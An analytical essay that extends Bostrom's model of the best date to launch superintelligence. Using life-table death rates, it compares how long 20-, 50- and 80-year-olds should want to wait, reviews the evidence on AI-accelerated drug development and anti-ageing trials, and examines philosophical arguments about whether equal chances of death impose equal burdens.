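In the model, if a successful launch gives a person a very long life, the few years before it matter little compared with the centuries after it. She therefore does best by maximising her chance of being alive after a successful launch. This is her chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, 1 − p, where p is the extinction risk at that time.

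Waiting changes both numbers. Over the next year she loses a share of her survival chance equal to her mortality hazard, m. Safety work meanwhile cuts the extinction risk by about r × p, which raises the chance of success by r × p / (1 − p) in proportion to what it was. So waiting another year pays as long as

r × p / (1 − p) > m

Bostrom's formula reduces to the same rule as m1 approaches zero. The rule also holds when the hazard changes with age, which his formula doesn't allow.

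If the risk of extinction, p, starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, p / (1 − p) is 1 at first, so waiting raises the chance of success at a proportional rate of about 10.5% a year. The 80-year-old's annual risk of dying is 4.6%, so she gains by waiting. Three years later the risk of extinction is 36%, and waiting longer would raise the chance of success at a rate of only 6.0% a year. Her annual risk of dying at 83 is about 6.2%, so she should want the launch then.

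The 20-year-old's hazard is so low that waiting pays for much longer. After 27 years the extinction risk is 2.9%, and another year's wait would raise the chance of success by about 0.3%, roughly the hazard of a 47-year-old. The 50-year-old should want to wait about 15 years. (Hazards at ages between those in the life table are estimates that assume steady percentage growth, and past 80 the growth matches the share of 80-year-olds who reach 90.)

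A constant hazard gives quite different answers, and how they go wrong depends on which constant one picks.

| Best wait in years | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard stays at today's level | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| Hazard set at 1 divided by average years left | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Hazard rises with age | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| Extinction risk at the date in the row above | 2.9% | 10% | 36% |

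Holding each person's yearly risk of death at today's level makes the calculated wait too long for everyone, because it ignores aging. If the 20-year-old's risk never rose, she could expect to live about 1,400 more years without any help from AI, so Bostrom's full formula would never have her launch. Estimating the yearly risk as 1 divided by the average years left, as Bostrom does for the average person, makes the calculated launch too early for everyone. It gives the 20-year-old a 1.7% chance of dying next year, over twenty times the real figure.

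These waits also depend on success bringing a very long life. If it brings 1,400 years rather than an endless life, the 20-year-old waits about a year longer, and the other two waits hardly change. Discounting at 3% adds another year or so at each age. If success brought only a few more decades, the years before the launch would matter a lot, and whether the 20-year-old should take the gamble at any date would depend on her break-even risk, the highest extinction risk at which she can still expect at least as many years of life with a launch as without one.

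### How much each person loses on someone else's date

The next table gives each person's chance of being alive after a successful launch, for a launch today and on each of the three preferred dates.

| Launch date | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 3 years | 63% | 63% | 54% |
| In 15 years | 88% | 80% | 15% |
| In 27 years | 93% | 69% | Almost 0% |

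The 80-year-old loses nearly everything if the launch comes on the date the 20-year-old prefers, since she would have to live to 107 to see it. The 20-year-old's loss is also large, but smaller, at 30 percentage points if the launch comes on the date the 80-year-old prefers. The date the 50-year-old prefers is a poor compromise, because the 20-year-old loses 5 points and the 80-year-old loses 39.

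Bostrom describes this conflict without putting numbers on it. He says the old are more likely to die soon, while the young and healthy can wait longer without much risk of dying before the launch. People whose lives are going badly could also rationally accept more danger for a chance at something much better. He concludes that, other things equal, the old, sick, poor and miserable should prefer earlier launch dates than people who are comfortable and secure.

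Under the waiting rule, a fatal illness can give a young person more reason than a healthy old person to want an early launch. Suppose a 20-year-old has an illness that will kill her in about three years. Her hazard of death is about a third a year, so if safety improves at 10% a year, she should want an immediate launch at any extinction risk below about 76%. The limit is about 30% for a healthy 80-year-old, 3.6% for a healthy 50-year-old, and 0.7% for a healthy 20-year-old.

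Poor people have reason to wait less, mainly because success would improve their lives more. With 3% discounting, the wait is 11.3 years for someone whose life after success would be no better than now, and 4.1 years for someone whose life would be ten times better. Poverty also shortens lives, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that poor people will die sooner on average, even though poor countries have younger populations.

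He adds that what people say they want may not match these interests, because they may disagree about how dangerous AI is or care about future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in the present circumstances, and mentions that he is 58. Under the waiting rule, with American death rates, a 58-year-old would wait 11 or 12 years, so waiting may well be in Haggstrom's own interest too. But nothing suggests that he based his view on how long he has left to live.

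Concern for relatives also narrows the disagreement between old and young. Bostrom thinks its effect is roughly neutral, since grandparents who love their grandchildren should accept later dates and grandchildren who love their grandparents should accept earlier ones. That may be right about the average date, but it overlooks the narrowing. If the grandmother, daughter and grandson in the earlier example each count the others' survival as worth half their own, the grandmother's best wait rises from 3 years to about 6, and the grandson's falls from 27 to about 11. The gap between them shrinks from 24 years to about 5, and the grandson gives up more than his grandmother does.

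Individuals are more impatient than humanity as a whole because they face their own deaths. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of a launch against the other dangers that build up while the world waits. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that it is rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even riskier gambles, because this means that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Under the waiting rule, this selfish incentive to accept risk is strongest for the old.

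### Faster safety work brings the dates together

The three ages disagree much less when the extinction risk falls quickly. These are the best waits from a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in the extinction risk | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 34 years | 10 years | Launch today |
| 10% | 27 years | 15 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 6 years | 3 years |

When the risk halves every year, the preferred launch dates are about five years apart. When it falls by 1% a year, they are 34 years apart, and the 80-year-old should prefer launching today at a 50% risk to any delay. Many real 80-year-olds would refuse, since people don't usually value their five-hundredth year as much as their next one. The conflict remains when the initial risk is lower. With a 10% risk that falls by 10% a year, the 80-year-old should want the launch today, the 50-year-old in about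 6 years and the 20-year-old in about 17.

Waiting a year is worthwhile even at 80 if the risk falls by half in that time, but only for someone fairly young if it falls by 1%. People of every age therefore have a reason to want more safety research, however long they think we should wait.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on dividing the time before launch into two stages. In the first, nobody can build superintelligence yet, and safety researchers work on weaker systems and theory. In the second, a system exists but its makers hold it back from full deployment, and researchers can test and change the system itself, perhaps with its help.

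He expects safety to improve fastest right after a system exists. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. For his average person, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5% a year.

If the system in the same scenario existed today, all three people would want at least the 1.3-year pause under the waiting rule. The pause cuts the extinction risk from 50% to 26% and raises the 80-year-old's chance of being alive after a successful launch from 50% to 69%. She should then want the launch. The 50-year-old should want to wait another five years and the 20-year-old about another 26, because even slow safety progress outweighs their low risk of dying in the meantime.

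The 20-year-old gains little from those extra years, though. Her chance is 74% after the short pause and 83% on her own best date, 27 years from now. A brief pause in the later stage is therefore a much better compromise than any date under steady progress, but only if the early burst of safety work happens. That is an assumption about research nobody has done yet.

Moving fast through the earlier stage, by contrast, mainly helps the old. If superintelligence is ten years away by default, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then, Bostrom finds that his average person would do best to skip the ten years if possible and launch after a 1.3-year pause. Compared with waiting the ten years and then pausing for 1.3, this raises the 80-year-old's chance from 31% to 69%, but lowers the 50-year-old's from 79% to 73% and the 20-year-old's from 83% to 74%. The reason is again the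 2.5% hazard, which the two younger people will not face for a long time.

### Making the wait cheaper

People would have less reason to hurry if they were less likely to die while waiting. Medicine that slows or reverses ageing might reduce that risk without superintelligence, and so might cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

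Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough could push the best date back considerably, and that it would do so as soon as people could see it coming. Suppose we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. He says that it might then make sense to launch in 50 years, because the wait would cost less than ten years of waiting costs at present. (Five years at the full death rate plus 45 at a tenth of it equals 9.5.)

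That arithmetic depends on death rates themselves falling by 90%. If the treatment only slowed further ageing, the arithmetic would fail for the old, and the conflict between old and young would widen. The 80-year-old would be 85 when the treatment arrived and would still have about an 8% chance of dying each year, a risk almost nobody survives for 45 years. The 20-year-old would keep roughly the yearly risk of a 25-year-old, and the best wait for her would grow from 27 years to about 38.

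If death rates at every age instead fell by 90% five years from now, the 80-year-old's best wait would rise from 3 years to about 12. The 20-year-old's would also rise, to nearly 40, so their preferred dates would be no closer together. But the 80-year-old would lose much less by accepting a later launch. If the launch came in 27 years, she would have roughly a 40% chance of being alive after a successful one, instead of almost none.

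Bostrom also tried a case in which everyone's hazard drops to 1/1,400 as soon as a superintelligent system exists. With a 50% risk and the safety burst described above, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He calls the change fairly modest and attributes this to the early burst of safety progress and to discounting.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it matters a great deal. A reader complained that the paper models safety progress in great detail but gives the main alternative way of saving lives only a few paragraphs and a sensitivity check. That criticism seems fair. Bostrom replied that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait optimal, but that technical progress has been slow and treating the whole world could be expensive. He has some hope that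 AI short of superintelligence could speed up this progress, and he gives that as another reason to pause as late as possible. In the paper he is more doubtful about quick results, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most people.

Cryonics would reduce the harm of waiting, because someone who died before the launch might still benefit from it. Another reader argued that anyone willing to take a large gamble on superintelligence should favor cryonics even more, since it also offers a chance of a much longer life without endangering everyone else. If a successful launch gave a preserved person a 50% chance of revival, the 80-year-old's best wait would rise from 3 years to between 6 and 7, and her chance of being alive after a launch in 27 years would be 49%. The real chance of revival is unknown, because nobody has revived a preserved person.

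Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current cryonics methods preserve people well enough for later revival, and have done for decades. He doubts that many people will use them, because hardly anyone signs up, the social obstacles look formidable to him, and being cut off from one's friends and one's own time makes the idea less attractive. But an 80-year-old could sign up without waiting for the rest of the world. If she thinks the chance of revival is good, she has less reason to want an early AI launch than her age alone would suggest.

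### What the model leaves out

The waiting rule counts only ordinary deaths against delay. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order, all of which Bostrom mentions, could also kill people during the wait. If such dangers added 1 percentage point a year to everyone's chance of dying, the best wait from a 50% AI risk falling by 10% a year would drop from 27 years to about 15 at age 20, from 15 to 11 at age 50, and from 3 to about 2 at age 80. The wait shortens most for the young because their other risks are so small, which narrows the gap between generations.

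Bostrom thinks the world may well become more dangerous just before superintelligence arrives, because weaker AI systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons or help set off a major war. When he doubles the hazard once a system exists, the best pause for a 20% risk shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, again assuming an early burst of safety progress.

Safety work might also stall. If the extinction risk stops falling, the left side of the waiting rule is zero, and from then on waiting only means more deaths at every age. That is a reason to launch for someone who expects a very long life from success, but someone who expects only a modest gain might reasonably decide never to launch. Bostrom lists ways a badly designed pause could cause a stall or something worse. Companies could spend their time on paperwork that doesn't reduce the danger, or the work could move to less careful countries.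 Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. In that last case the risk would rise during the wait, and an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old would both have reason to oppose the pause.

The rule also assumes that everyone knows the extinction risk and how fast it is falling. In practice people would learn about both over time. Bostrom models this with safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. He concludes that it is better to agree on a policy, such as launching only once the tests look good enough, than to set a launch date in advance. The 80-year-old and the 20-year-old would still disagree about the policy, since the 80-year-old should accept worse test results.

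In the model, failure always kills everyone at once. One reader objected that a failed or misused superintelligence might instead leave many people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The young would spend more years that way, so including this outcome would make their preferred date even later.

The model also leaves out people who don't yet exist. Another reader who rebuilt it found that a small sacrifice for their sake would allow a long delay. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for the average person, if she considers only herself, is 8 months away and gives her 1,120 expected years of life. If she would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, she could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. Under the waiting rule, an old person would sacrifice more by waiting that long. The 80-year-old would have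 about a 36% chance of being alive after a successful launch in 11 years, compared with 80% if the launch came today.

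## Whether AI could lengthen lives in time for people who are old now

Under the waiting rule, the 80-year-old gets a very long life on the day a launch succeeds. In reality, researchers would first have to develop, test and supply the medicine. She gains from an early launch only if AI speeds up medical research enormously, the result makes old bodies young again rather than just slowing their decline, it arrives within the 5 to 15 years she might still live, and she can get it. There is evidence that AI speeds up some of the research, but the rest is forecast or assumption.

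### How much AI has sped up medicine so far

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei has worked as a biologist, but he also runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he has an interest in the answer. He predicts that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

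He argues that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that a much larger number of talented researchers would find such tools at least ten times as fast. He doubts that the speed-up could be a hundredfold, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments must be done in sequence. He presents all of this as educated guesswork.

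The argument is plausible for discovery, where good ideas are scarce. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find and design drugs, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a review of the field, the company took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a drug candidate, compared with the usual three to five years. Such figures come from the company, and another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution about them.

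Rentosertib then had to go through the same trials as any other drug. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the second of the usual three phases, in which researchers divided 71 patients into four groups for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. The third phase, with about 320 patients treated for a year, began in September 2026. In the announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase if things go well. So AI may have saved one and a half to three and a half years at the beginning, but the rest is taking about as long as usual.

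AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), an anonymous site that links to its sources, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its research head rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so approval would come about seven years later. At current American death rates, more than a third of 80-year-olds die within seven years.

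China has moved faster. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, regulators there conditionally approved a COVID-19 pill, Mprosevir, whose developers took three and a half years to get from discovering the candidate to finishing its trials. An AI model helped narrow more than 100 promising molecules to nine within days. But a trial can show within weeks whether a COVID-19 pill works, while a trial of a drug to slow ageing could take much longer, because people age over decades.

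Most drugs also fail. According to FDA figures cited by the tracker, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third, for an overall success rate of 6% or 7%. The three phases together take two to seven years. AI could raise the success rate by choosing better drugs. Two early AI candidates have already failed, but a handful of drugs is too few to show whether AI improves the rate.

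### Why it matters whether a treatment reverses ageing

Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, describe ageing as damage that builds up in cells faster than the body can repair it. A treatment that slows ageing makes new damage build up more slowly, while rejuvenation repairs existing damage. An 80-year-old already has a lot of damage and, on average, 9.4 years in which to acquire more, whereas a 20-year-old has hardly any yet and will acquire almost all of it later.

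The 2024 life table shows how much this matters. Suppose everyone could start one of three treatments today. The first would halve the speed of ageing, so that someone who is 80 now would have the death rate of an 85-year-old in ten years. The second would stop ageing, so that everyone kept today's yearly risk of dying. The third would give everyone the body of a healthy 20-year-old for good.

| Average years left | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
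| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 59.7 | 32.0 | 9.4 |
| Ageing at half speed from today | 103 | 51 | 12 |
| Ageing stops today | 1,400 | 260 | 21 |
| Full rejuvenation today | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Halving the speed of ageing adds about 44 years to the 20-year-old's life and about three to the 80-year-old's. Stopping ageing adds only about 12 years for the 80-year-old, because her yearly risk of dying stays at 4.6%. With full rejuvenation, all three have the same future, so the 80-year-old gains slightly more than the others and has much less to lose if the launch fails.

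The old should be readier than the young to gamble on AI if it would bring full rejuvenation, but less ready if it would only slow ageing. If a successful launch only halved the speed of ageing, launching today would raise a 20-year-old's expected years of life at any extinction risk below about 42%, and an 80-year-old's at any risk below about 25%. With full rejuvenation, the limits would be about 96% for the 20-year-old and 99% for the 80-year-old.

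Partial rejuvenation falls in between. A single treatment that took 20 years off a person's body would give the 80-year-old about 14 more years and the 50-year-old about 18. The old gain the most only if the treatment takes them most of the way back to youth.

Amodei and Bostrom expect different things here. Amodei forecasts that human lifespan could double to 150, and he writes about slowing ageing. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another century's progress might double it again. But as he acknowledges, the earlier rise came largely from preventing deaths in childhood. That success is weak evidence that anyone can slow ageing. He also thinks Alzheimer's disease may become preventable while existing damage remains very hard to reverse, which would help a 50-year-old but do little for an 80-year-old who already has the disease.

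He adds that a lifespan of 150 might let people reach "escape velocity", meaning that each advance would keep them alive long enough to benefit from the next. He thinks most people alive today might then live as long as they want, but says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quotes the passage but summarizes it without that caution, as making humans functionally immortal. He suggests that someone who cared only about herself might accept a 25% chance of dying for a 25% chance of eternal life. For an 80-year-old, reaching escape velocity depends on what the first treatment does, since three extra years would give her little time to wait for the next one.

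Bostrom assumes full rejuvenation, including the regrowth of neurons lost to Alzheimer's. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), he said in an interview released on 19 November 2026 that a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years was perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". The calculation is conservative in that it leaves accidents and other causes of death at their present level, but it assumes the hardest part, that someone can return an old body to youth and keep it there. Neither the interview nor his paper offers clinical evidence for that. His paper also includes a case in which ageing remains untreated and success adds only 20 years for the average person.

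### What trials in people have shown

Kuruc and Manley report that rapamycin, a drug doctors already use to suppress the immune system, has lengthened healthy life in every animal species tested, by 25% in mice. The evidence in people is much weaker. Moel and colleagues (*Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year*, 2025) gave healthy older adults low weekly doses for 48 weeks. The drug didn't reduce fat around the organs, the main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue.

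Other trials use ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood. In a Swiss part of the DO-HEALTH trial, Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues (2025) found that a gram of omega-3 a day slowed several clocks by about three to four months over three years in people aged 70 and over. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six clocks. But no one has shown that people live longer when a drug slows their clocks. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a measure of ageing that researchers can trust even when they design drugs to improve it.

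No trial has shown that a drug lengthens human life by slowing ageing, and rejuvenating a whole person is even further off. Biologists of ageing disagree about how well they understand the process. In a 2020 survey cited by Kuruc and Manley, fewer than half of the experts moderately or strongly agreed that the field understands its basic mechanisms relatively well. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) reports that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries have slowed since 1990. It concludes that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

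None of this proves that ageing has a fixed limit. Naked mole rats stay healthy about ten times as long as most other rodents, and Greenland sharks live for hundreds of years. Kuruc and Manley also point out that little money has gone into the question, with research on the basic biology of ageing getting under 1% of the US National Institutes of Health budget in 2022. But they think it is too early in the research to tell how hard it will be to find treatments. Intelligence may be able to overcome many of the obstacles, but nobody can currently say how many.

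### The 80-year-old's chance of being there

The life table gives each person's chance of surviving ordinary causes until a treatment arrives. (The five-year figures are estimates made in the same way as the earlier ones for ages between those in the table.)

| Treatment arrives in | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | Almost 100% | 98% | 74% |
| 10 years | 99% | 94% | 44% |
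| 15 years | 98% | 90% | 17% |

Amodei wrote in 2024 that all the advances on his list could be achieved in 7 to 12 years, if powerful AI arrived early. That means between 2031 and 2036, or 5 to 10 years from now. On this forecast, one of the industry's most optimistic, the 80-year-old has a 44% to 74% chance of living to see the treatment. If powerful AI arrives five years later, her chance falls to between 17% and 44%.

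A frail 80-year-old has a lower chance than these averages and may also be the hardest to rejuvenate. The people with the strongest interest in faster AI development are therefore among the least likely to benefit from it.

The delay between launch and treatment also changes the waiting rule. If the medicine takes ten years to develop after a successful launch, and the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year as before, the 80-year-old must survive to 90 to be treated even if the launch happens today. By then her yearly risk of dying would be about 13%, so another year's delay would harm her more than the added safety would help, and her best wait drops from three years to zero. Even with the best launch date for her, her chance of living to get the treatment is only 22%. The 20-year-old's best wait drops by a much smaller proportion, from 27 years to about 23.

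Amodei thinks the time needed to test a drug could fall to about a year. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need big studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Death rates suggest he could be right about rejuvenation. Of 1,000 untreated Americans aged 80, about 46 die within a year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of 20-year-olds, about one would die, and a trial would show the difference almost at once. A treatment that halved the speed of ageing would prevent only about one death in the first year, so a trial would need many years or a huge number of people to detect the benefit. A short trial would still miss slow side effects such as cancer, though many 80-year-olds might reasonably accept that risk.

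### Whether ordinary people could get it

Amodei takes seriously the worry that only the rich would get life extension, but he is fairly optimistic about wealthy countries, where he expects competition to lower prices and voters to demand access. He is less sure about poor countries. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, and he stresses that this would take a huge effort.

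If a life-extending treatment took ten years to develop and another ten to reach a poor country, an 80-year-old there would have to live to 100 to receive it. Fewer than one in twenty American 80-year-olds do, and the share is lower where people die younger. So Bostrom's point that poor people have more reason to hurry holds for a poor 20-year-old, who could live through the delay. A poor 80-year-old would probably die before the treatment arrived, but she would face the same extinction risk as everyone else.

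Some people would refuse the treatment. Amodei calls this the opt-out problem, and expects most people to accept useful medicine eventually, as they have in the past. A launch would do little to lengthen the life of an old person who would refuse.

Still, the chance of benefiting doesn't have to be high for a launch to raise the 80-year-old's expected years. A 10% extinction risk from a launch today lowers them by 0.94. If success gave her a 1 in 20 chance of rejuvenation, the treatment would have to add about 21 years to offset this, roughly what she would gain from having the body of a 50-year-old. If her chance were 1 in 1,000, it would have to add about 1,000 years, and the launch would be worth it only if she valued years many centuries away nearly as much as next year. Present evidence doesn't show which of these chances is closer to the truth.

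## Whether equal chances are equal burdens

Someone could accept that the 20-year-old has far more years to lose than the 80-year-old and still think the risk is fair. On this view, a risk is fair if everyone who faces it has the same chance of harm. A launch gives everyone alive the same chance of death, so the 20-year-old has no special reason to object to the risk.

In ordinary cases, equal chances of harm aren't enough to make a risk fair. Suppose two people work at a machine that has a 1% chance of breaking down each year. Because of where they stand, one would lose a finger in a breakdown and the other would lose a hand. Their chances of injury are the same, but the second worker bears a greater burden and could reasonably ask for higher pay or to swap places half the time.

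Parfit (1978) points out in *Innumerate Ethics* that some economists officially hold that it makes no sense to call one person's loss greater than another's, even if one loses an arm and the other a finger. This view would rule out the comparison between the workers, but few people can believe it about injuries like these.

Part of the view's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five technical meanings, one of which is the probability of harm. Professional risk analysts usually mean the probability multiplied by how bad the harm would be, as Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. The two workers face the same risk only if "risk" means probability, and the same is true of the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old. Anyone who thinks the launch is fair to both therefore has to explain why fairness should depend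 on probability alone.

### Five measures of the burden

The table compares the two for a launch today with a 10% extinction risk. The last four rows give the years each person could expect with a launch minus the years she has left without one.

| Measure | Age 20 | Age 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of death | 10% | 10% |
| Expected share of remaining life lost | 10% | 10% |
| Expected years lost | 6.0 | 0.9 |
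| Age at death if the launch fails | 20 | 80 |
| Net years, if success lengthens no lives | −6.0 | −0.9 |
| Net years, if success halves the speed of ageing | +33 | +2 |
| Net years, if success brings full rejuvenation at once | +1,200 | +1,250 |
| Net years, if full rejuvenation takes ten years to arrive | +1,200 | +550 |

Equal probability is the easiest standard to apply. An official who must divide a danger among citizens can give each of them the same chance of harm without judging whose life is worth more, which is why countries have drafted soldiers by lottery. But suppose launching an AI carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, including a 20-year-old and a man with one hour to live. The man would lose at most an hour, so it is hard to see how he bears the same burden as the 20-year-old, who could lose decades.

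The case for measuring a loss as a share of what a person has is that nobody can lose more than everything. Losing $1,000 ruins a person who has nothing else, just as losing $100,000 ruins a richer one. But this measure works badly for partial losses. If equal shares were equal burdens, taking 30 years from the 20-year-old would be no worse than taking less than five from the 80-year-old, or half an hour from the dying man. A defender could say that the measure applies only to death, which takes everything. But it would be strange if the number of years lost mattered in every case except when someone loses all of them.

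Expected years lost gives the right answer about the dying man, for the same reason that losing a hand counts for more than losing a finger. Its answer is much harder to accept when the probabilities differ, since it treats a 64% risk for the 80-year-old as no worse than a 10% risk for the 20-year-old. Few people would say that someone who will probably die tomorrow has no heavier a burden than someone who will probably survive. MacLean raises a different doubt in *Longevity*, where he argues that the value of a life can't be reduced to satisfying one's interests, including the interest in living longer. One beach holiday more or less makes no difference to how valuable a normal life was, even if the person was looking forward to it. That seems plausible for a few extra years at the end of a long life, but much less so for the forty or fifty years in which a 20-year-old would do most of what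 she does in her life.

Comparing whole lives puts the 20-year-old in a far worse position, since she would die having had a quarter as much life as the 80-year-old. Parfit gives a good argument for comparing whole lives. Suppose many people spent yesterday in agony, while one woman had only a minor pain. Today we can spare her a day of agony or spare each of them a day of minor pain. Over the two days, each person we don't help will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain, so she seems to have the strongest claim only if we look at today alone. Parfit concludes that past suffering counts when we decide who is worst off. If so, past years of life presumably count too.

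The length of a whole life is a poor measure of how a launch affects someone. If the launch fails, the 20-year-old whose illness will kill her in about three years dies at 20 instead of 23. Her life is sixty years shorter than the 80-year-old's, but nearly all of that difference is due to her illness. Having such a short life might give her a special claim to help, but it doesn't make her loss of three years a heavier burden than the 80-year-old's loss of nine.

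The net result seems the fairest measure to the case for a launch, because people judge most dangers, such as heart surgery, along with what they get in return. By this measure, the comparison between ages depends on what success brings and when. If success does nothing for anyone's lifespan, the 20-year-old loses most. If it brings full rejuvenation at once, the 80-year-old gains slightly more than the 20-year-old, but a ten-year delay more than halves her gain and barely affects the 20-year-old's.

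A very high risk with a very large prize is a counterexample to measuring burdens by expected years. With a 90% extinction risk and full rejuvenation, the 20-year-old's expected years rise from 60 to 140, so by this measure the launch benefits her, even though she would very probably die at 20. Bostrom calculates that the average person would break even at a 97% risk if the only choice were to launch today or never, but he recognises that most people don't value years this way. He says few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once, even with $10,000 added. A gamble that someone would refuse is still a burden on them even if its average result is good.

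Expected years lost therefore seems to be the best measure of the danger alone. The net result seems to be the best measure of the danger and the benefits together, provided that years in the very distant future count for less. The 20-year-old and the 80-year-old bear equal burdens only on measures that ignore how much life each has left.

### Whether everyone loses the same thing

The best defence of equal chances is that two people who each lose the rest of their lives lose the same thing. The philosopher John Harris calls this the anti-ageist argument in *The Value of Life* (1985). Everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of her life, and none of us knows how long that will be. If two people want equally strongly to go on living, each suffers the same injustice if her life is cut short, whether she is 17 or 70.

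Harris supports this with two examples. In one, a man with cancer and about six months to live has an accident, and the rescuers pass him over because other victims have longer to live. Harris thinks this does the man a double injustice, because his bad luck in getting cancer becomes the reason for refusing him help. In the other, a lecture theatre catches fire with students aged 17 to 55 inside, and the rescuers can't save them all. Most people would think it invidious for the rescuers to shout "youngest first!"

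The argument doesn't depend on ignorance about when we will die. An actuary can tell the 80-year-old that she has 9.4 years left on average, but Harris says that time she knows to be short may be as precious to her as a longer time is to somebody else. Bostrom cites some evidence that old people value their time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This supports Harris's claim about how much the old want to live, but the study doesn't compare them with the young, and an equal desire to live wouldn't make their losses equally large.

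Harris himself gives the best counterexamples to the anti-ageist argument, and he admits that they are a problem for it. In one, a cancer drug would give 120,000 people an extra month each, and another drug, for the same cost, would give 1,000 people ten years each. In the other, two patients need the only place on a dialysis programme, and one would live for six months with treatment and the other for ten years. Most people favour the patient who would live for ten years, even though both have an equally strong wish to live.

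Harris replies that counting years has embarrassing results too. If 70 is a full life, it favors saving one 15-year-old, who would gain 55 years, over two 45-year-olds, who would gain 50 between them. It also favors giving a month each to 121,000 people over giving ten years each to 1,000, which comes to only 120,000 months. These are good objections to adding up years across people, but they don't apply to a comparison between one 20-year-old and one 80-year-old, which involves no adding up. He concludes that each person's wish to live deserves the same respect, however long she has left, except in choices between someone who has had a normal span of life and someone who hasn't.

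John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) supports equal chances for a different reason. He imagines having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. He refuses to add up the losses of the five because no single person suffers the total. He reasons that if he saves the one, none of the five suffers a greater loss than the one would have suffered.

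This supports treating the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old alike only if their losses are equal. John Sanders, a critic of Taurek, describes the coin toss as a way of acknowledging each person's "equal potential loss". When losses are unequal, Taurek compares them one pair at a time. He sees no reason why a stranger should accept a severe pain to spare him a milder one, however many others would also escape a milder one. By the same method, the 20-year-old could compare her loss with the 80-year-old's and find hers larger.

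Taurek says it would be permissible for him to save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, because the first stranger would be allowed to save his own arm. Parfit replies that we may give priority to ourselves and to people close to us, but that this doesn't let a bystander give the same priority to one stranger over another. Parfit accepts that tossing a coin would have some value because it would give the person who might lose an arm a chance. But he thinks this is outweighed because, if that person won, the other would die. That seems right, so fairness in chances can be outweighed when one person has much more to lose.

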